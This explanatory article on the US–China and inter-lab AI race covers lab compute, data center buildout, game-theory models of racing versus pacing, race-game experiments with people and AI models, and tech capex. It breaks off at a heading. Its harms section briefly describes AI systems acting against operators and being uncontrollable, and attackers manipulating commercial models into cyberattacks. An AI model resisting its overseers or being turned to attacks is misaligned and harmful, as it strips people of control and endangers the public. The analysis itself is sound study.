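# The AI race between companies and states, and whether the AI buildout speeds up or slows harm to society

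## What the AI race is and what is being built

The AI race is a competition in which companies and states speed up their work on artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear a rival will get ahead. The main companies are labs, which develop AI models at or near the frontier, the set of most capable models at a given time. Cloud companies own most of the computing hardware and supply it to the labs. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, treat AI as a source of wealth and military strength.

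The labs need compute most, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute comes from specialized chips in data centers, which need a great deal of electricity. The buildout is the construction of the chips, the data centers, and their power supply. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), five technology companies now spend more each year on long-lived assets than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

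### Who competes

The five labs that use the most compute are all American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses power figures, financial filings and analysts' reports to estimate how much compute each lab used at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents. The Nvidia H100 is a common AI chip, and a lab's H100 equivalents are the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

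| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | rents from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
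| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The ranges are too wide for outsiders to be sure whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. Competitors in the race also do business with each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Companies that rent to rivals earn some money from the race even when a rival is winning.

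Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that the five frontier labs together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the buildout is much larger than the contest to train the best model.

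China's main labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and the AI groups inside Alibaba and Tencent. They work with far fewer chips than the American labs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the big American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. Many Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. The Chinese models are cheap, and developers use them heavily. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies made all of the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. American companies build on them too, including the coding startup Cursor, which based its own model on Moonshot's Kimi.

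In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the China specialist Kyle Chan described American labs as fixed on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chan explained as AI that can do basically any mental task a human can. Chinese officials, Chan said, care more about diffusion, the spread of AI into factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. Private investment drives the American effort, while state planning drives the Chinese one. Chan and the other guest, the former White House official R. David Edelman, both thought that "race" oversimplifies the situation, though Edelman added that people on both sides see it as a race and act accordingly.

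Nearly every other country is a buyer. Edelman described European officials at the Munich Security Conference as anxious about depending on American firms, which Washington could order to cut them off, and hardly happier about depending on Chinese technology. In TIME's *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, the Goldman Sachs executive Jared Cohen pointed out that a few countries hold an essential piece of the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's best chips, with machines that can't work without Dutch, German and Japanese suppliers. The Gulf states have land and spare power. Electricity is a limit for most of the rest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares the 30 gigawatts that American AI data centers may need by late 2027 with national power generation. That is about 5% of America's and 2.5% of China's, but it would be a quarter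 of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

### What a data center does for AI

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that a lab uses to train models, do research and serve customers.

In training, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of data, including much of the text on the internet. Training a recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that if every person on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. Labs finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once, each capable of trillions of calculations per second.

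Research takes more compute than the training run that produces the finished model. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial data to train on, and build models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies for which figures exist. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which the final runs for released models took roughly 10%. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader could match the result for a fraction of the price. Their data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they neither confirm nor refute this.

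Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time someone sends it a request. A typical chatbot answer takes around 100 trillion (10¹⁴) calculations, so a single frontier training run takes about as much computation as a trillion answers. ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users, who would use the same amount with a thousand answers each. The IEA found that newer uses such as video generation, long reasoning and agentic work (in which a model carries out a task over many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI was using about half its compute for inference and half for research and training.

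All three jobs need chips that exchange data very fast, so engineers pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans can't remove all the heat from the AI rack, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. At peak times, cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40% to the computers' power draw.

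People in the industry measure a data center by its power, not its floor space. An ordinary one draws 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the IEA. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computers at the largest AI site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses 800 on average. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. All data centers together used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, a share the IEA expects to reach about 3% by 2030. Computing power is growing faster than electricity use because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the doubling time for the computing power of newly sold AI chips at nine months.

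### How the race took shape

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation*, 2017). The State Council wrote that China had to take the initiative because developed countries were already making AI a major strategy for competitiveness and national security.

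Five years later, on October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced export controls that restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and make advanced chips of its own. In the announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified the rules by citing China's weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own citizens. One of them, Thea Kendler, also cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which the Chinese government had adopted partly out of worry about its rivals.

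The rules came before most people had used a capable chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, on November 30, 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing products ever. Ostrovsky puts its weekly users at 50 million in 2023 and about a billion in June 2026. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its competitors also rushed to build data centers.

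By the summer of 2025, the race was official American policy. On July 23, the Trump administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by stating that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan aims to speed up innovation, mostly through lighter regulation; to build more data centers, chip factories and power plants; and to sell American AI to allies while denying China the best chips. Axios (2025) interpreted it as permission for industry to move as fast as it likes, in contrast to the safety concerns of the Biden years. President Trump said the same day that America had started the race and would win it, though Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected that nobody had named a prize or a finish line.

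### Five kinds of harm

The AI buildout may speed up one kind of harm from AI and slow another, so it is more useful to consider each kind separately.

Accidents and loss of control are harms that nobody intends. They range from a faulty automated decision in a hospital or on a power grid to a capable system that acts against its operators' wishes and cannot be stopped. Many researchers worry most about the second case. The Chinese and American governments both acknowledge the problem in their AI plans. The Chinese plan calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and the American plan includes investment in methods for controlling AI systems.

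Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes with AI. Cyberattacks are the standard example. The IEA warns that AI could make them easier and more powerful, and Cohen notes that attackers have already manipulated commercial models into carrying them out. Other forms of misuse include fraud, help with building weapons, and mass surveillance.

AI can eliminate jobs and increase inequality even when it works as its makers intended. Employers need fewer people for some kinds of work, so wages for that work fall and more of the income goes to the owners of the models and machines. China's State Council listed changes in employment among the dangers of AI as early as 2017.

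Loss of skills and wellbeing affects the users themselves. A student who hands every essay to a chatbot may never learn to build an argument, and a lonely person may end up talking to a chatbot instead of friends. These harms build up slowly, and they are hard to measure because the people affected usually chose the service and often like it.

Local and financial damage comes from the buildout itself rather than from anything the AI does. When xAI installed gas turbines to power a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers, although some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. The builders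 can no longer fund construction from their own cash and need money from capital markets, so if AI earns less than investors expect, lenders and pension funds could take the losses.

### Two questions about the buildout

The buildout brings pollution and strained finances sooner, because they arrive with the construction. Its effect on the timing of the other four kinds of harm is less clear. More compute lets labs train stronger models and run more copies of them, which could put a dangerous ability into more hands earlier. But data centers are expensive and slow to build, and their cooling equipment makes them visible from space. As long as the strongest AI needs them, few organizations can produce it and governments know where to look. Any delay helps if people use it to adapt laws, cyber defenses and schools, which takes years.

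A society's exposure to AI is how far its work, schools, public services and private life depend on AI or are affected by it. Both leading governments want more of it. Under the Chinese plan, AI would be used in education, medicine, pensions and the courts, and the White House wants to spread American systems throughout the world. A country that holds back might do better, because it could let others discover the faults first and keep skills that people elsewhere lose. But it cannot avoid every effect, because some are spillovers, which reach people who never adopted the technology. A criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital that has never used one, and a firm that avoids AI can still lose customers to a foreign competitor that uses it.

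## Why competitors speed up even when all would rather slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon backed the idea. So the leaders of four of the five labs with the most compute say they would accept a slower race. The obstacle, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), is that a firm may expect its competitors to carry on at full speed without it, and so decide against holding back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps determine when that reasoning is sound.

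### A race between two players

Suppose two labs, or two countries, compete for a prize. The numbers here are invented. A player who races while the other holds back wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, they are tied and each expects 50. Racing can also cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and does harm of size D to each player, even one who held back. The chance of disaster is 0 if both hold back, 15% if one races and 20% if both race.

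A player's expected payoff is the prize times the chance of no disaster, minus D times the chance of disaster. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, the racer gets 0.85 × 100 − 0.15D, or 85 − 0.15D, and the other gets −0.15D. If both race, each gets 0.8 × 50 − 0.2D, or 40 − 0.2D.

| What the players do | D = 200 | D = 400 | D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
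| One races | racer 55, other −30 | racer 25, other −60 | racer −65, other −150 |
| Both race | 0 each | −40 each | −160 each |

When D is 200, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing gets a player 55 instead of 50, and if the rival races, it gets them 0 instead of −30. Both players therefore race and get 0, although each would get 50 if neither raced. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

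When D is 400, a player who expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 50 instead of 25. If that player expects the other to race, racing is better, with a payoff of −40 instead of −60. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each player expects the other to do.

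When D is 1,000, holding back is better in either case, though only just if the rival races (−150 against −160).

Under the same formulas, racing is the better choice against a rival who holds back as long as 85 − 0.15D is more than 50, which means D below about 233. Against a rival who races, it is the better choice as long as 40 − 0.2D is more than −0.15D, which means D below 800. The second threshold is much higher because a racing rival has already created most of the danger, and joining in adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If joining added only 1 point, the threshold would be 4,000, and if it added nothing, no disaster would be big enough to make a player hold back against a racing rival. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how large that added danger is.

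### Rivals that trade safety for speed

The example treats the chance of disaster as fixed, but in a real race it depends on how careful the competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

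Teams also differ from the players above in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At enmity 0, a team is just as happy if a rival builds a working AI as if it had built one itself. At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They then solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

The table below applies their formulas to a case where the maximum capability is 2, so the luckiest team gains twice as much from its capability as it could from dropping all precautions. The percentages are chances of disaster.

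| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. More surprisingly, information about the other teams can raise it too. A team that knows nothing about the others can't tell whether lowering its safety would win the race, so it lowers it less. When every team can see the others, the leader has to lower its safety until the runner-up stops trying to overtake it. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, so closer races are more dangerous. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

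Adding teams can lower the danger instead of raising it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Each firm in their model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes into speed. Firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate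 and hope to be the one that wins." The same thing happens in the invented example when the rival races and D is between 200 and 800, because the expected loss from racing is then smaller than the loss from standing aside.

Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. With only a few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on compute could therefore do harm in a market with three labs and good in a market with ten, although we can't tell from the model which side of the critical number the real industry is on.

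### Rivals that can see and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, whereas real labs adjust their speed all the time and watch one another, so they can reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises on its own at a steady rate below top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet. The hazard tends to grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, and a pause does not remove it until the threshold has caught up.

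A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Before that, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The firms can race, or they can pace. Pacing means that the leading firm waits for the follower to catch up and then both advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold. Which of these can last depends on how high the hazard from racing is, and there are three regions:

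- If the hazard is low, the firms race. Each of them earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither wants to slow down.
- If the hazard is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would prefer pacing (strictly so, away from the lower edge of the region), but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- If the hazard is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. A firm gains by keeping to the safety threshold for a while even when its rival never slows.

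In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, the boundaries between the regions are hazards of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time, and they set the hazard at 0.9. A firm with a small lead then earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It earns 0.3448, about 1.5% more, if it races straight away, and that difference is enough to keep it racing.

When the hazard is low, both firms are content to race, unlike in the usual story of firms trapped in a race they dislike. They are content partly because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster and doesn't consider harm to anyone else. A hazard that looks low to a firm could therefore be far too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of these wider losses.

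Faster progress on safety also helps pacing. If the threshold rises at 90% of top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries in the numerical case fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. But if the threshold starts so far behind the leader that it would take a long time to catch up, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the danger.

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. Labs use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and showing it. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret until the delay runs out. If the safety threshold rises at half of top speed and the delay is six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the lead remains. Pacing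 therefore survives at an intermediate hazard only if the delay is short enough, while at a high hazard it survives any delay and at a low hazard it fails at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to showing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research group METR work inside the company.

Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once and can use it only to decide how far to cut corners. It makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms interact repeatedly and can use it to detect cheating. Openness between labs is therefore most useful when they have an agreement and can respond to violations, and it could backfire if it only reveals how close the race is.

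### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to express the effect of rivalry in months. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower takeoff is usually safer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

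Gan compares the race with a rule that binds every lab to the same research share, chosen to maximize their combined payoff. In a third case, there is no contest because the prize is awarded without regard to speed.

| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
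| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Takeoff still finishes at such tiny shares because compute in the model keeps doubling every six months.

A racing lab has three reasons to hurry. It wants money sooner rather than later, it counts only a third of the danger it creates because the other two labs bear the rest, and it wants better odds of winning the prize. Gan measures these pressures by how much a month's delay would have to reduce danger before a lab would accept it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, which is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Labs under a common rule accept a month's delay if it cuts this total by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that, the neglected danger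 for 0.005 and the desire to win for 0.075.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the contest explains, because the answer depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points lower under the common rule than under racing. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. But if Gan first makes each lab count the full danger of its own research, the chance of catastrophe drops to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Measured by length of takeoff, removing the contest alone adds 37 of the 51 extra months.

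Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates of how real labs behave. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the racing share at 50% and sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose that share. The 18-month racing takeoff is therefore an input, and the 69 months under the common rule are the model's result. The direction of the result is more reliable than any of its numbers, which change with the inputs. If the racing takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose the 50% share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, less than the neglected danger does.

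Gan also varies the number of labs. Two racing labs take 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take 14.6 months, with an 81% chance. In these figures, the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates. This matches the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues for the industry as a whole, but not for how each firm behaves.

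Labs could end the contest without a rule on speed if they all published their findings about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take into account all of the danger it adds, because its research would advance a frontier they all share. In the model, this slows labs to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats it as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

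### Would a bigger danger stop the race?

The invented example suggests that players hold back once the disaster is bad enough. Researchers disagree about whether states and labs would do the same, because they disagree about which game describes the real race.

Those who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma argue that each country gains by continuing, whether or not the other stops. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Soon after, a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a version of this argument, saying that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion and that a halt by America alone would give China an enormous advantage.

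Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman disagree in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues summarize it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a race to superintelligence makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely, so each state does better with mutual restraint than with winning. On this reading, the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. States race because they doubt each other, so they need a way to check that the other side has stopped.

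Roussel and colleagues try to find out when each reading is right, using a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does. The harm from a catastrophe can be larger than the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit, and that each pauses whatever the other does if it is more than about 8.9 times. Between those thresholds, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. The thresholds in the invented example are 2.3 and 8 times the prize, so quite different assumptions give similar results.

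When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty about who would win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint no longer guarantees victory. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, they instead fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is well ahead may pause on its own while the weaker one races, since the weaker state has little to lose and a small chance of overtaking.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments and the public increasingly fear loss of control, which would make a voluntary moratorium more likely. This part of their argument is weaker. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the Biden administration's order on AI safety and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence suggests that people worry more, but it does not show that any government now thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be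 good. The American government has since made winning the race its official plan. Two of the paper's seven writers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a larger danger does nothing to slow the race. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost and takes the prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the disaster hits both players equally. The expected loss from disaster is therefore the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two options.

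In an invented example, the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 400 in a disaster. The leader expects 80 − 80 − 10, or −10. The follower expects −80, because it faces the same risk of disaster without a chance at the prize. Leading is therefore better than following by 70, even though the leader expects a loss. If the loss from a disaster rises to 1,000, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200, and the difference is still 70. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the suicide region, which widens as the disaster gets worse.

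A player who believes its own safety work is better than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, a disaster with a loss of 400 adds 40 to the advantage of leading, and one with a loss of 1,000 adds 100. The players most worried about disaster then speed up because of that worry. Tan argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's lab have all justified their part in the race this way.

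Whether the cost of disaster cancels out depends on whether one player's restraint is assumed to lower the danger. If a player waits in Tan's model, the rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so waiting changes only who wins. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses might still get there first, and that its system would then be safe, so its restraint lowers the danger for everyone. Tan accepts a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the think tank RAND, in which a high enough cost of disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where mutual restraint is stable, but he thinks it describes the time before a race begins.

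So the models mostly describe different moments and different players. A lab with a large share of the world's compute considerably reduces the danger by slowing down, and it has time to see whether others follow. A small lab, or any lab that thinks its rival is weeks from deploying, is closer to the case Tan models. Sharing the prize helps even in that case, because in Tan's model the reason to deploy first disappears as the follower's share approaches half, whatever the size of the disaster.

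### People and AI models in a race game

All of these models assume that players calculate well and care only about their own payoff. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points every round. Against a Safe rival, choosing Unsafe earned 2.4 points and choosing Safe earned 1.0. Against an Unsafe rival, the two choices earned 2.0 and 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

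The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. The loser faced no setback and kept the points from the rounds.

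The prediction registered before the experiment was that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher. Instead, they chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and they chose it often at every level. Their answers to a separate test of how much they like risk did not predict their choices either.

The rules partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, the chance of a setback after one such move is only 10%. The expected payoff from making that move is about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying tied. Players therefore have a strong incentive to edge ahead at all three levels of maximum risk.

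Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were nearly twice as high. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it later. The evidence for an effect of race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead after two Safe moves were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han found all of these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

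Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven AI models as the players. They kept the same rules and three risk levels, and added races with three to five players. Before interpreting any choices, they tested whether the models understood the game with 41 questions about its rules, payoffs and current state. The models could often recite the rules but still lost track of the race or miscalculated a choice's payoff. Some changed their play when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or just changed the required answer format.

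Two models that chose Unsafe equally often could react quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect, so the results don't support the prediction that larger fields race harder. They aren't good evidence against it either, because a model that can't keep track of the score is not really responding to the competition. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and instructions they tested.

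Neither experiment can show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group working alone. In the game, only a winner can suffer a setback, and a player who loses to a reckless rival keeps every point from the rounds, whereas the theoretical models all assume a disaster that hits both sides. The players were individuals with points at stake, with no investors to answer to and no way under the rules to sign an agreement and inspect the other side. When an AI model picks a button marked Unsafe, that is evidence of how it plays this game, but very little evidence of how it would behave if put in charge of a real safety decision.

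## Why companies spend so much on data centers

Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Listed companies report it every quarter, so outsiders can see how fast each one is building, regardless of what its executives say about slowing down.

### How much they spend

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint (2026). Analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half. On October 30, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the newest company figures, which leave out Oracle, in *Follow the CAPEX*. The other four companies had spent over $210 billion in three months, 84% more than a year earlier.

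The forecasts differ partly because they cover different companies. The market research firm TrendForce includes the five above and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in its October forecast, which EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports. The credit-rating agency Moody's includes the five American companies and CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out AI chips, as Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) explains.

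| Companies | Period | Capital expenditure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | January–June 2026 | $330 billion | Mint |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | January–September 2026 | over $515 billion | Fitzgerald |
| The same four | all of 2026, company plans | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| The five American companies and four Chinese ones | 2026, forecast | $957 billion | EconoTimes |
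| The same nine | 2027, forecast | over $1.5 trillion | EconoTimes |
| The five American companies and CoreWeave | 2027, forecast | over $1 trillion | Key4biz |

None of these totals includes SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its data centers in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. But the totals do include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion last quarter, and the rest went to things like warehouses.

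Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. TrendForce expects spending on AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, but the number of servers to rise by only about 36%, so the average server would cost about 40% more. It would also be more powerful, but TrendForce attributes part of the higher cost to shortages, especially of memory chips, and part of the higher budgets to advance payments that suppliers ask for.

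The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. That is already more than the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection by Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than railroads, highways or telecom networks took.

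### Why each company thinks it has to

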